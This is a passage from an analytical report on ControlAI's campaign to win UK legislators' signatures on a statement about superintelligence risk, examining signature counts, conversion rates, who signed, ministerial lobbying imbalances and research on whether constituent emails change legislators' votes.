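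Her account supports ControlAI's view that ignorance was the problem. About 80–85% of the parliamentarians she met in the first months were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. One staffer said ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom handle constituents' problems, and some peers have none. This may explain why unsolicited emails worked better than she expected. Busy parliamentarians valued having 45 minutes to ask basic questions, and several said they otherwise heard mainly from technology companies promoting AI's benefits.

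Other obstacles had little to do with ignorance. Some parliamentarians thought that a country unable to keep videos of suicide off the internet had no hope of controlling superintelligence. García Martínez would answer that this was a reason to act before the technology existed. One assumed that a company's board would stop any project that became too dangerous, and García Martínez would ask whether boards always prevent harm. She noticed that party mattered less than she had expected, and less than whether someone had studied computing or worked on problems such as climate change.

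She also learned to discount compliments, because parliamentarians are polite and rarely tell a visitor that she has wasted their time. She learned more from a signature, an introduction to a colleague or an offer to host an event.

One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez's explanation to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" and added that they could go home very aware and still not know what to do. She now mentions practical steps earlier in the conversation. A backbencher can sign the statement the same day, without waiting for a bill or the government's permission.

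### How much a signature is worth

The ease of signing is also a reason to doubt that the pledges will hold. A parliamentarian who signs gives up no time or money and need not do anything afterwards. A Labour MP can sign without even departing from the party's manifesto. Judging whether such pledges hold when the party whips want something else requires evidence from other campaigns.

Two members of Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that works with ControlAI, compared the campaign with eight others in a post by lgonza (2026) and rated its request as a high commitment. Their example of a high commitment is publicly backing specific legislation, which can put a career at risk. The campaign statement names no bill, so the rating seems too high, even if the word "extinction" makes signing riskier than joining a parliamentary group on the environment.

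ControlAI replies that a signature begins a longer process. Its staff can later ask a signatory for something harder, such as a question to a minister or an amendment. ControlAI also began counting public declarations, meaning speeches, articles or major interviews in which a legislator it had briefed explicitly mentioned extinction risk from AI or preventing superintelligence. Miotti and colleagues reported 21 of these in the UK when the campaign had well over 100 supporters. At most about one supporter in five had therefore made such a declaration, and the share was lower if some legislators had made several.

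That is a better measure, because a legislator who writes an article has to know the argument and defend it. It still doesn't show how anyone would vote. Low-risk signatures also create a problem for the common-knowledge argument. Cautious people will sign only if the risk is small, but if everybody knows the risk is small, colleagues learn little from a signature about what the signatory really thinks. ControlAI needs some signatories to do more than sign, or later ones will have little reason to be encouraged by earlier ones.

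### Sounding extreme

The staffers who warned against using the word "extinction" presumably feared it would make a legislator look like a crank. This danger is greatest at the beginning, when a few early signatories can shape how everyone else sees the cause. Miotti and colleagues accept part of this argument. They expect governments to ignore a demand that comes from only one small faction, so they want support from many parts of society.

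They also think the subject is hard to polarise, because practically nobody wants to die and extinction would not spare the rich or the members of any party. This argument overlooks that people can oppose a ban without wanting extinction. They can think it improbable, or fear that a rival country would build superintelligence anyway, and a company may have billions of dollars depending on that view. A commenter on *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, a forum post about the plan, objected on the grounds of "mistake vs conflict theory". Mistake theory holds that politics goes wrong mainly because people lack information, while conflict theory holds that it goes wrong because their interests clash. ControlAI's plan depends heavily on mistake theory, though its leaders expect companies to lobby against them, and Miotti says his estimate of success already allows for that.

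John Zaller argued in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) that people who follow politics tend to move towards a position when leaders of all parties endorse it, and to divide along party lines when the leaders divide. The British campaign has supporters from the Labour left to the Conservative right, which gives it some protection against a partisan split. But these supporters are backbenchers, and party leaders could still take opposing sides once a government has to choose between a ban and economic growth.

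There is some evidence that ordinary people do not find the subject absurd. *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, which reports five studies with 2,147 participants in the US and China, found that people regard preventing human extinction as a priority that deserves far more resources. The median American participant put the chance of extinction this century at 5%. The questions covered extinction in general, so the results don't show whether people blame AI. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, published by MIRI, an American research non-profit that shares ControlAI's fears, argues that the speaker's manner matters most. It claims that listeners treat the danger as shameful to mention if the speaker seems ashamed, and as serious if the speaker seems to think it obvious. García Martínez's results are consistent with this, but both accounts come from committed advocates recalling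 their own conversations.

Warnings can also lose their force over time. In 1972, Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in which the public becomes alarmed about a newly discovered problem, realises how much a solution would cost, and gradually loses interest. Legislators who warned of extinction in 2025 may have less credibility in 2030 if nothing terrible has happened, even if they were right to worry. The statement gives no date, which protects them a little. ControlAI tries to sustain attention through repeated contact, and Miotti and colleagues say that a one-off open letter produces only a brief burst of news coverage. They cannot yet know whether legislators will still be listening after several years.

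### Extinction and present harms

Many people who worry about AI would rather legislators focused on discrimination, fraud or lost jobs. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) cites a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today, and replies that one can care about both. *AI Risks* (2023) describes rival factions whose members often promote their own view without acknowledging the others, and warns that lawmakers who miss what lies behind the arguments could misunderstand the stakes.

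In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim of distraction in survey experiments with 10,800 people in the US and UK. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. Those who read about catastrophe became more concerned about it, but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants in general worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

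This is good evidence that hearing about extinction does not make people worry less about other things, but it is weaker evidence about Parliament. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. A citizen can worry about two things at once, but debating superintelligence leaves the House less time for other subjects.

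Anyone who thinks talk of extinction crowds out attention to other harms has to show how. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers one common version of the argument, that such talk creates hype and investment that draw attention from real problems. The paper observes that ChatGPT's success may have caused both the investment and the talk, and that more investment need not mean less concern about present harms. The effect on Parliament probably depends on what signatories ask for next. A law requiring companies to test their models and disclose the results could also help with fraud or bias, while a ban on superintelligence would do little about either.

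A more serious objection for ControlAI is that the risk of extinction may not move people to act at all. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. Participants read about various harms from AI, and the researchers measured how willing they were to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) reports that environmental harm scored 100 on the resulting index, job losses 58 and extinction 14, the lowest of all. The top score of 100 suggests that the index is relative, so 14 would not mean that 14% of people were willing to act. Trippenbach and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, likewise argue that warnings of extinction have failed to produce a lasting public movement and that campaigners should talk about more immediate harms.

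The critic who reports the trial still credits ControlAI with persuading legislators. This is consistent with the trial because a parliamentarian in a 45-minute meeting can ask questions and has an obvious next step, unlike a member of the public who reads a short text. The trial is more worrying for the part of ControlAI's strategy that relies on public pressure. The critic would start with harms that people can see and widen the subject later, as happened in Britain when the death of Molly Russell, a teenager who had seen harmful content on social media, helped lead to the much broader Online Safety Act. Miotti and colleagues reject this approach. They blame the environmental movement's failures partly on its lack of focus, and think that a coalition built on assorted grievances would accept laws that leave superintelligence legal. If they are right, ControlAI has to accept a smaller public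 following to keep its demand clear.

### Ministers and backbenchers

Most of the parliamentarians whom ControlAI has met are backbenchers or peers, who do not decide government policy. Ministers do, and AI companies meet ministers often. lgonza and a co-author went through the British government's published records of ministerial meetings from the last quarter of 2024 to the end of 2025:

| Recorded meetings with ministers about AI | AI industry and its allies | ControlAI |
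|---|---|---|
| All departments | 530 | about 1 |
| Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | 314 | 0 |

The authors calculated that industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1 at the technology department. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had 37 meetings there, compared with 28 for everyone outside industry. The 8.7 ratio doesn't match the meeting counts, since 314 industry meetings to 28 others would be about 11 to 1, so the authors may have classified some meetings differently in different rows. They also declare a conflict of interest, because some of ControlAI's staff founded Torchbearer Community and ControlAI could comment on a draft.

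They also acknowledge that ministers are supposed to meet companies affected by their policies, so a large number of meetings does not prove undue influence, and that the records leave out informal contacts and meetings with special advisers, so the true totals are probably higher. Even so, it seems very unlikely that any error is large enough to reverse the finding that ministers hear about AI overwhelmingly from people who sell it.

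Critics of lobbying often cite a study of nearly 1,800 American policy questions, which found that average citizens had almost no independent influence on policy, while organised interests had a good deal. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* replies that money matters most on technical subjects that few voters notice, and less once a subject is prominent enough to lose politicians votes. ControlAI is trying to make superintelligence that prominent. Backbenchers are the politicians most willing to meet a small organisation with no contacts. They can also question ministers in public, and prime ministers choose most of their ministers from among them.

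The plan always included the executive, and ControlAI has briefed the prime minister's office. Miotti and colleagues say they want to work more with the executive in Britain, and more on bills and amendments. Until they do, the campaign depends on backbenchers to make its case to ministers who hear a different one from the industry several times a week.

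## How the number of UK signatories grew, from late 2024 to 2026

By 5 May 2026, 125 British legislators had signed ControlAI's campaign statement. Most figures on how the campaign reached that total come from ControlAI, or from lgonza and a co-author, who relied on ControlAI's website, its report on 2025 and conversations with its staff. But ControlAI publishes the signatories' names, so anyone can check the total.

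### What the statement commits a signatory to

ControlAI's statement has four sentences. The first reports that Nobel laureates, scientists and the heads of AI companies have called on the world to make preventing extinction from AI a priority, as they did in the 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*. Because this sentence only reports their view, a parliamentarian can sign without sharing it.

The statement's next sentence praises specialised AI, such as systems used in science and medicine, for helping growth and public services. This lets an MP sign without seeming hostile to technology. The sentence leaves out general-purpose systems like ChatGPT, which are neither specialised nor superintelligent and are what most of the companies facing regulation sell.

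The next sentence makes the boldest claim, that "superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security." The word "would" makes no exception for a system that its developers had learned to control. Anyone who takes the sentence literally has a good reason to want a ban, because few governments would knowingly license something that compromises national security. However, the statement does not define superintelligence, and "security" is vague enough to cover cyberattacks or a hostile state building superintelligence first, so an MP could sign with those dangers in mind without considering extinction.

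The statement's only request is in its last sentence, which says the UK should secure AI's benefits and reduce its risks by "delivering on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". Labour made that promise in its 2024 manifesto. Signatories do not have to agree on what the regulation should contain, who should enforce it or when it should start, and signing does not mean endorsing a ban, a treaty, a shutdown power or a particular bill.

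ControlAI wanted much more than the statement asked for. Replying to a reader in 2025, García Martínez described a licensing regime for advanced AI under an independent regulator. Developers would need a licence to train any model using more than 10^25 computing operations. Large cloud providers would need their own licence, as would developers whose applications made a licensed model more capable. The regulator could also prohibit superintelligence and AI that improves itself. The statement contains none of these proposals, though ControlAI's web page for it separately asks parliamentarians to introduce the group's draft bill.

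ControlAI used blunter wording for other audiences than in its British statement. *Sign our open statement*, the version for the public, declares that AI "threatens human extinction" and asks for rules to prevent the development of dangerous models. Its statement for German legislators includes an international regime to prohibit superintelligence. The milder British text probably attracted more signatures, but each signature shows less about what the signatory wants.

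Summaries of the statement are often stronger than the statement itself. In August 2026, ControlAI's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, said that prohibiting superintelligence could prevent extinction and linked to the campaign's supporters just below. A casual reader would assume that the supporters had endorsed a prohibition. Miotti describes them more accurately as lawmakers who recognise superintelligence as a national security threat.

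### From first contact to parliamentary action

lgonza and the co-author describe ControlAI's method as a funnel with five stages: outreach, briefing, signature, public statement and parliamentary action. At first García Martínez looked for parliamentarians who had already shown an interest in AI. This was slow and reached few people, so she began writing to others without an introduction.

She advises campaigners to follow up relentlessly. Parliamentarians receive so much correspondence that one or two unanswered emails may only mean they were busy that day. She says nobody got angry about the reminders, and some people thanked her. At the end of a meeting, she tries to ask who else might be interested. She has also got meetings just by greeting someone by name in the lobby.

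Two ControlAI staff led most of the early briefings. Besides the experts' warnings, García Martínez used a YouGov poll that ControlAI had commissioned, in which 79% of respondents supported a UK AI regulator and 87% wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe before release. She also brought newspaper articles, which parliamentarians often asked to keep. She argued that engineers have to show that a bridge will hold and drug companies have to test their medicines, so AI developers should meet a similar standard. She wanted to give parliamentarians points they could remember and repeat, since constituents and colleagues might ask why they had signed.

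After the briefing, ControlAI's staff ask for a signature, and later for a public statement or some action in Parliament. Far fewer people take these later steps. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings by May 2026, but a shutdown amendment it helped draft that March had only 11 co-sponsors.

### The count

Accounts of when the briefings began range from September to December 2024. ControlAI says it has systematically briefed UK lawmakers since November 2024, while lgonza and the co-author date the start to December. The 125 signatures average a little over seven a month if counted from December, or about six a month from September.

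The earliest total is 24 "UK MPs and Officials", from ControlAI's *Our Campaign*, an undated page that seems to date from about March 2025. Figures for the autumn come from ControlAI's social media posts (2025). Later figures come from two journalists, Hersey (2025) in *More than 100 UK lawmakers call for AI regulation* and Ahmed (2026) in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, a column for Fortune.

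| Date | Supporters | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| About March 2025 | 24 | ControlAI |
| Early November 2025 | 85 | ControlAI |
| 11 November 2025 | 90 | ControlAI |
| 9 December 2025 | More than 100 | Hersey |
| January 2026 | More than 110 | Miotti |
| 5 May 2026 | 125 | lgonza |
| 30 July 2026 | More than 125 | Ahmed |
| 21 August 2026 | More than 125 | ControlAI |

The campaign gained about 60 supporters between March and early November 2025, or seven to eight a month. It then added at least 15 more in roughly five weeks. From December to May the pace fell to about five a month, and the published total has hardly changed since.

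If each signature made the next one much easier to get, as ControlAI hopes, we would expect the pace to have kept rising for longer than it did. Perhaps most of the legislators who were easy to persuade had signed by spring 2026, and the rest were waiting for far more colleagues to go first. The pace may also have stopped rising because ControlAI was putting more effort into amendments and other countries by then, or the rise may only seem to have stopped because "more than 125" is a round figure that its staff may not have updated.

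ControlAI announced on 9 December 2025 that it had passed 100 supporters, and called them the world's first such coalition to recognise the threat from AI. City AM reported that the group, led by figures including Lord Browne and the former environment minister Lord Goldsmith, was urging Keir Starmer to resist American pressure against strict regulation. Miotti asked for more than the supporters had signed up to, telling the Epoch Times that countries should prohibit superintelligence and start work on an international agreement to halt its development everywhere (Friedman, 2025, *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI*). The technology department replied that existing rules covered AI and that its position had not changed.

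Friedman's article also needed a correction because it originally listed Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as backers of ControlAI's campaign, when they had signed the 2023 statement that the campaign cites. The mistake is understandable, because the campaign statement mentions eminent scientists before it gives the signatories' own views.

### Who the signatories are

According to lgonza and the co-author, 93 of the 125 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords. The other 32 belonged to the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which make laws on matters such as health and education. ControlAI's public list on 16 May 2026 confirms nearly all of the reported total, with 120 different names: all 32 devolved members but only 88 from Westminster. ControlAI may not yet have added some supporters, or they may have preferred not to appear.

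The table uses the names on that list. Its sizes for the Scottish and Welsh legislatures are from before the elections of 7 May 2026, and its size for the Lords is approximate.

| Legislature | Listed supporters | Members | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| House of Commons | 44 | 650 | 6.8% |
| House of Lords | 44 | about 800 | about 5.5% |
| Scottish Parliament | 16 | 129 | 12.4% |
| Welsh Senedd | 9 | 60 | 15.0% |
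| Northern Ireland Assembly | 7 | 90 | 7.8% |
| All five | 120 | about 1,730 | about 7% |

lgonza and the co-author put the campaign's share at about 8.9% of all parliamentarians, without saying how many parliamentarians there are. For 125 people to make up 8.9%, the total would have to be about 1,400. That is close to the membership of the Commons and Lords together, and some 300 too few for all five bodies. The authors therefore seem to have counted the devolved supporters but left their colleagues out of the total. Dividing like by like gives about 7% for the five bodies, or between 6% and 7% for Westminster alone.

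The campaign has won support from the largest share of members in the Scottish and Welsh parliaments, which have no power over national security and no vote on a Westminster bill. Their members can still raise the subject in their parties and in public, but they don't count toward support for a bill at Westminster. The 25 Scottish and Welsh supporters signed before the May elections. Nine days after the elections, the list still gave all of them their old titles, whether or not they had kept their seats.

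ControlAI does not list its supporters' parties, so the MPs' parties here come from the 2024 election results. Labour candidates won 25 of the 44 supporting MPs' seats, which is most of the MPs on the list but only 6% of the 411 Labour elected. All four Greens and all four Plaid Cymru MPs elected that year had signed, as had five of the nine from the Scottish National Party. The campaign is cross-party, but few MPs from the two largest opposition parties had signed, with three of the 121 Conservatives and one of the 72 Liberal Democrats on the list. None of the five MPs elected for Reform UK had signed.

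In the Lords, by contrast, Conservatives are the largest group of signatories, with roughly 17 of the 44 peers, followed by Labour and the independent crossbenchers with about nine each. Two bishops have also signed. Peers do not face re-election and their parties have less control over them, which may explain why so many Conservatives signed in the Lords and so few in the Commons.

At least 18 supporters have the title "Right Honourable", which usually indicates a current or former senior minister, party leader or official. They include John Whittingdale, a former Conservative culture secretary; Baroness Evans of Bowes Park, a former Leader of the Lords; and Lord Butler of Brockwell, who headed the civil service. Fourteen of the 18 are peers. The other MPs include Bob Blackman, whom Conservative backbenchers elected in 2024 to chair the 1922 Committee, which represents them.

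None of the Labour MPs on the May list appears to have been a minister at the time. Ministers have to defend government policy in public, so they were unlikely to sign a statement reminding the government of a promise it had not kept. Some supporters had held front-bench posts for their parties. Viscount Camrose has spoken on technology for the Conservatives in the Lords, and Lord Clement-Jones has done so for the Liberal Democrats. Naomi Long, the Alliance Party leader, has been Northern Ireland's justice minister.

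Some of the Labour MPs were also on poor terms with their leadership. Since the 2024 election, the party had temporarily suspended at least four of the 25 for rebelling: John McDonnell, Rachael Maskell, Brian Leishman and Neil Duncan-Jordan. Such MPs risk little by embarrassing a minister, though ministers may find them easier to ignore.

### The reported conversion rate

lgonza and the co-author report that about 48.5% of the politicians ControlAI briefed went on to support the campaign. They count only politicians who did not already support the cause before the meeting. They also leave out people who signed without a meeting, for instance by email, and those who signed in person before the briefing had started.

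These exclusions are reasonable for measuring how persuasive the briefings are, but they mean that the rate does not account for all 125 signatures. If ControlAI had briefed 160 eligible politicians, a rate of 48.5% would produce about 78 supporters, leaving about 47 who signed in some other way. The authors attribute only five to ten supporters to constituents' emails. Perhaps dozens signed after an email from ControlAI's staff, or perhaps the rate is based on a number other than 160. Nobody outside the campaign can tell, because the authors do not give the two numbers used to calculate the percentage.

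The increase from one in three in May 2025 is uncertain for the same reason. If ControlAI calculated both rates the same way, about six in ten of those briefed since then must have signed. But García Martínez did not mention any exclusions when she gave the earlier rate, so part of the increase may come from a change in how ControlAI counted.

A larger problem is that parliamentarians choose whether to accept a briefing. Miotti says ControlAI began by sending unsolicited messages to all UK lawmakers. Even if each of the 160 meetings was with a different person, more than nine in ten of the roughly 1,730 legislators had never had one. People who give a stranger 45 minutes to talk about AI are probably more curious or worried about it than those who ignore the email. The 48.5% is therefore a rate among willing listeners, and we can't assume that half of the remaining legislators would sign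 if ControlAI briefed them.

Some legislators may also have known ControlAI already. lgonza and the co-author write that it began with no parliamentary contacts, but several signatories, including Lord Browne and Alex Sobel, had already backed its deepfakes campaign. "No contacts" is therefore an exaggeration, though the effort still looks efficient for about three full-time staff.

The rate also doesn't measure the effect of the briefing itself, since some of those who signed after a meeting might have signed after reading an email. ControlAI could measure this effect by choosing at random which parliamentarians to invite first, then comparing their signatures with those of the rest a few months later. The comparison would have to include everyone invited, whether or not they accepted. Without such a test, the most reliable figure is that about 7% of British legislators had signed.

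### What signatories have said in their own words

Signatories who speak publicly about AI go beyond the statement to varying degrees. Browne (2026), the former Labour defence secretary, argued in a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI that all governments should in principle be able to agree on a prohibition. He called this an "opportunity to avoid engineering our own extinction". Hunt, another Labour peer, called for Britain to lead an international pause in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, which discusses the risk of losing control of military systems and quotes Dario Amodei on the possible destruction of all life on earth. Sobel went furthest by introducing a bill.

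Baroness Berger, also Labour, agrees about the danger, and told Ahmed that the world faced an "existential risk" from companies racing towards superintelligence. But when she described what success would mean to her, she began with serious investment in Britain's own AI, and also mentioned formal recognition of the threat and "guardrails". She worried that the country relied entirely on American and Chinese models and was losing its stake in the technology. A stronger British AI industry is compatible with a ban on superintelligence, but a government could give Berger most of what she asked for without banning anything.

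The Conservatives quoted by City AM in December 2025 were more cautious. Lord Goldsmith complained that governments were far behind the companies even as senior figures in AI were "blowing the whistle". Viscount Camrose, a former AI minister, wanted binding global rules with "tripwires" for very powerful models, so that developers would have to test them and equip them with off switches. Under his proposal, companies would continue to build such models under supervision.

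Of these six signatories, Browne, Hunt and Sobel, all Labour, have asked for a ban or a moratorium. Browne and Berger called the threat existential or warned of extinction in their own words, and Hunt did so by quoting Amodei. Goldsmith and Camrose mentioned neither extinction nor a ban in the remarks City AM reported.

Six people are a small and unrepresentative sample. Most signatories have said little about superintelligence in public, and those who write articles or talk to journalists are likely to hold stronger views than the rest. A letter from September 2026 is better evidence of support for a ban. In it, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham to back Sobel's bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

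## Constituent emails and letters, and whether they change legislators' positions

ControlAI briefs legislators and runs online tools that help members of the public write to their own representatives. ControlAI says on its home page that over 100 UK lawmakers support the campaign partly because of "thousands of messages from people like you", but its published figures can't establish that the messages had this effect. Better evidence comes from experiments in American state legislatures, where a few messages seem to have changed some votes on bills that most voters were not following.

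### From a postcode to an email

British supporters enter their postcode on ControlAI's *Write to your MP* page, which finds their MP and generates an email for them to send. Over 3,000 people had used the tool by September 2025. By convention, MPs take up matters only for their own constituents, so an email matched to the sender's MP by postcode has a claim to an answer that one from outside the constituency would not.

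ControlAI's *How You Can Help* asks supporters to contact a lawmaker by email, letter or phone, which it says takes one to three minutes. For people who want to help regularly, it suggests MicroCommit, which gives them a weekly task that takes about five minutes.

Supporters outside the UK and US copy a standard email from ControlAI's *Write to your representative*. They only need to fill in the official's title and name, their own name and where they live. In the email, the sender quotes the 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, objects that several large companies are trying to build superintelligence anyway, and asks the legislator to call publicly for new laws and help form "a coalition aimed at banning superintelligence". The standard text contains nothing about the sender's life or personal reasons for writing.

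Another campaign group, PauseAI, asks users for more effort. Its *Email Builder* also supplies suggested text, but it leaves some blanks for users to fill in and advises them to read about the recipient and explain why they care.

Constituents who use ControlAI's tools ask for more than its staff do. ControlAI describes the British tool as a way to call for legislation prohibiting superintelligence, while MPs who sign the campaign statement call only for binding regulation. An MP who signs after receiving constituents' emails has agreed to less than they wanted. This difference may help ControlAI, since the statement looks moderate beside a demand for a ban.

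The tool pages also invite people to subscribe to a weekly newsletter, join a Discord group and follow ControlAI on X. Subscribers then get further requests to act, so someone who sends one email can end up sending several. ControlAI's *How to Help* tells organisations to find the relevant officials themselves, write to them directly, offer them ControlAI's policy brief and report back after contacting more than five.

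### Ten thousand emails and five to ten signatures

By May 2026 ControlAI had more than 200,000 people on its mailing list, about a quarter of them in the UK, according to lgonza and a co-author. The UK subscribers had sent over 10,000 emails, most since mid-2025.

Most of ControlAI's letter-writing happens in the United States. Miotti reported that more than 30,000 people sent over 160,000 messages to American and British lawmakers between December 2024 and January 2026, or roughly five each. If about 10,000 of the messages were British, American subscribers had sent about one message each and British subscribers about one for every five subscribers. The difference may be partly because an American has two senators and a representative to write to, while a British voter has one MP. By June 2026 ControlAI claimed more than 195,000 messages.

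The British total is large for a small organisation, but across 650 constituencies it averages only about 15 emails per MP over more than a year. The emails were surely not spread evenly, and some MPs may have received none.

lgonza and the co-author estimate that five to ten parliamentarians signed the campaign statement because of these emails alone. That works out at 1,000 to 2,000 emails per signature. At three minutes an email, supporters spent 50 to 100 hours on each one. By comparison, about half of the parliamentarians ControlAI briefs go on to sign, so two 45-minute meetings with two staff members present would produce one signature for about three hours of staff time, plus the time needed to arrange the meetings. Supporters' time costs ControlAI nothing, of course, and many of them would not otherwise have spent it on the campaign.

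The estimate of 1,000 to 2,000 emails per signature is not a reliable guide to how many emails ControlAI would need to win more signatures. It comes from people close to the campaign, who do not explain how they decided that emails alone had been responsible. An MP who signed after hearing from constituents might have signed anyway after hearing from ControlAI's staff. The MPs who responded may also have been the easiest to persuade, in which case the next 2,000 emails would achieve less.

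The estimate could equally be too low, since it leaves out MPs who accepted a briefing because constituents had written, then signed after the meeting. The emails could also account for a larger share of the Commons signatories than the total suggests. If all five to ten were MPs, they would make up 11% to 23% of the 44 MPs on ControlAI's list in May 2026.

The timing of the signatures also doesn't help much in showing whether emails changed MPs' positions. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, writes that signatures became easier to get once the campaign had 40 to 50 supporters. Around then, more constituents were using the email tool, which made the subject more prominent for MPs. But existing supporters had also begun introducing ControlAI to colleagues, MPs could see that people they trusted were taking part, and deepfakes and other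 harms from AI were drawing more attention. All of these would increase the number of signatures, and nobody can separate their effects from the total alone.

### Experiments with real votes

To test whether messages change votes, researchers have to choose at random which legislators receive them. Otherwise supporters may write mostly to legislators who already agree, and the messages will look more persuasive than they are. Daniel Bergan, a communication researcher at Michigan State University, has run two such experiments. He worked with coalitions that were already trying to get citizens to contact lawmakers about major legislation (MSUToday, 2023).

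His first experiment, published in 2009, tested emails about a New Hampshire bill on smoke-free workplaces. Volunteers emailed some state legislators but not a randomly chosen comparison group. *Writing Your Representatives*, a forum post that reviews the research, reports an average of three messages per legislator and a rise of 20 percentage points in votes for the bill.

In the second experiment, Bergan and Richard Cole had constituents phone randomly chosen Michigan legislators about an anti-bullying bill. The calls made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support it, according to an abstract published by Washington Monthly. Bergan (2015), in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*, adds that the effect did not depend on the legislator's party, the legislator's gender, or how competitive the district was.

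These effects are large for so little effort, and they concern recorded votes, which matter more than polite replies. Both results were statistically significant. But Michigan has only 148 state legislators. If Bergan and Cole had divided them into two equal groups and compared the votes, the margin of error could have been as wide as 16 points either way. Adjusting for factors such as party makes the comparison more precise, but the true effect could still be well below 12 points. Two experiments by the same researcher, each on one bill, are also weak evidence of what will happen on other subjects.

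New Hampshire's House also has 400 members for a small population, so a handful of emails represents a much larger share of a member's constituents than it would in Britain.

| | Residents per legislator | Messages per legislator | Messages per 10,000 residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire experiment | about 3,300 | 3 | about 9 |
| ControlAI's UK emails, to May 2026 | about 106,000 | about 15 | about 1.5 |

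An MP would need to receive nearly 100 emails to match New Hampshire's rate per constituent. We don't know whether legislators respond to the number of messages or to the share of constituents behind them. ControlAI could test the effect of sending more emails to each MP by choosing 100 constituencies at random and concentrating its requests there. The same 10,000 emails would then give each of those MPs about 100, and ControlAI could compare the share who signed with the share in the other 550 constituencies.

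One possible reason a few messages could change a vote is that legislators often don't know what their constituents think. In *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), Daniel Butler and David Nickerson tested whether giving legislators this information affects their votes. They surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals for a special session in 2008, then gave half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with local opinion.

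The New Mexico result could help or hurt a campaign, depending on what constituents want. ControlAI can point to national polls that favour regulation, but a poll of the MP's own constituency would be closer to what worked in New Mexico. A template email shows only that one constituent cared enough about the subject to spend a few minutes on it.

Later research was less encouraging. Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter invited 2,346 American legislators to look at data on their constituents' opinions, and only 11% did. Those who looked were no more accurate about local opinion afterwards. Perhaps the New Mexico figures had more influence because they concerned an upcoming vote. If so, emails should matter more when MPs are considering a bill or amendment than when they are deciding whether to sign a general statement.

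In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) report four experiments, conducted with three lobbyists in two state legislatures, on whether lobbyists' policy expertise changes legislators' positions. They found no evidence that it does. In the fourth experiment, the same kind of information did have an effect when a legislative staff member provided it, so legislators apparently distrusted the source more than the content. These results concern lobbyists, and sceptics could easily misapply them to constituents' letters.

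Those results have little bearing on constituents, who offer legislators votes rather than expertise. They are more relevant to ControlAI's briefings, in which a campaign group supplies the expertise. Still, legislators who have never thought about superintelligence may be easier to persuade than those who already have a position on a bill. García Martínez also regularly cites eminent scientists, which may reduce the distrust that Camp and colleagues found.

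### Form letters and personal letters

When letters were handwritten, a politician who received 10,000 of them had good reason to think that many people cared. Email weakened that inference. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* observes that producing 10,000 messages now costs a campaign about as much as producing 100. Interest groups responded by organizing mass email campaigns more often, partly to keep their own members involved, and filled legislators' inboxes with duplicates. Legislators and their staff had to find new ways to interpret the messages.

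In 2010 the Congressional Management Foundation, an American non-profit that advises congressional offices, asked congressional staff which kinds of contact would influence a legislator who had not reached a firm decision. In *Communicating with Congress* (2011), it reported that 88% thought individual emails would have at least some influence, compared with 51% for form emails. In-person visits scored higher than both. The survey measured staff opinions rather than votes, and staff may overestimate how carefully they read. But they had no obvious reason to invent such a large difference between the two kinds of email.

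The condition about firm decisions matters because a legislator with a settled position can dismiss 50 opposing emails as coming from people who would never have voted for them. ControlAI has an advantage because many MPs had no view on superintelligence before 2025. That advantage will shrink if the issue becomes partisan, even though greater public attention would make each MP more worried about ignoring it.

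Evidence from British offices is mostly anecdotal. In 2010 Dominic Raab, then a new Conservative MP, asked the campaign group 38 Degrees to take his email address off its website, complaining about the burden of identical messages. Offices commonly group such messages and send everyone the same reply. MPs have few staff, and template emails about superintelligence compete for their time with urgent casework, such as helping a constituent who faces eviction.

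WriteToThem, a British service run by the charity mySociety, has long blocked copied letters to make messages harder to dismiss. *WriteToThem for campaigners* says the service also checks that the representative's server accepted each message, then asks senders whether they got a reply. Replies would give ControlAI a better measure than the number of emails sent, especially if it could separate standard acknowledgements from answers that committed an MP to something.

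A full address helps prove that the writer lives in the constituency, though anyone can copy an address from a public source. A detail about the writer's job or family is more convincing, because a campaign can't easily supply one for thousands of people. Two dozen letters with such details may well influence an MP more than several hundred copies of one text. Nobody has tested this exact comparison on British MPs, but the personal letters would have more influence if offices treat effort as a sign of how strongly the writer feels.

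Even a sincere constituent may struggle to get a meeting. The Scholars Strategy Network describes an experiment in which a political group asked 191 members of the US Congress for meetings about an environmental bill. Everyone due to attend had donated to political campaigns, but the researchers randomly varied whether the request described them as donors or only as constituents. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew they would meet donors. Meetings are easier to get in Britain, where most MPs hold regular surgeries to talk with constituents. A ControlAI supporter who books an appointment is probably harder to ignore than one who sends a form email.

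### Letters written by AI

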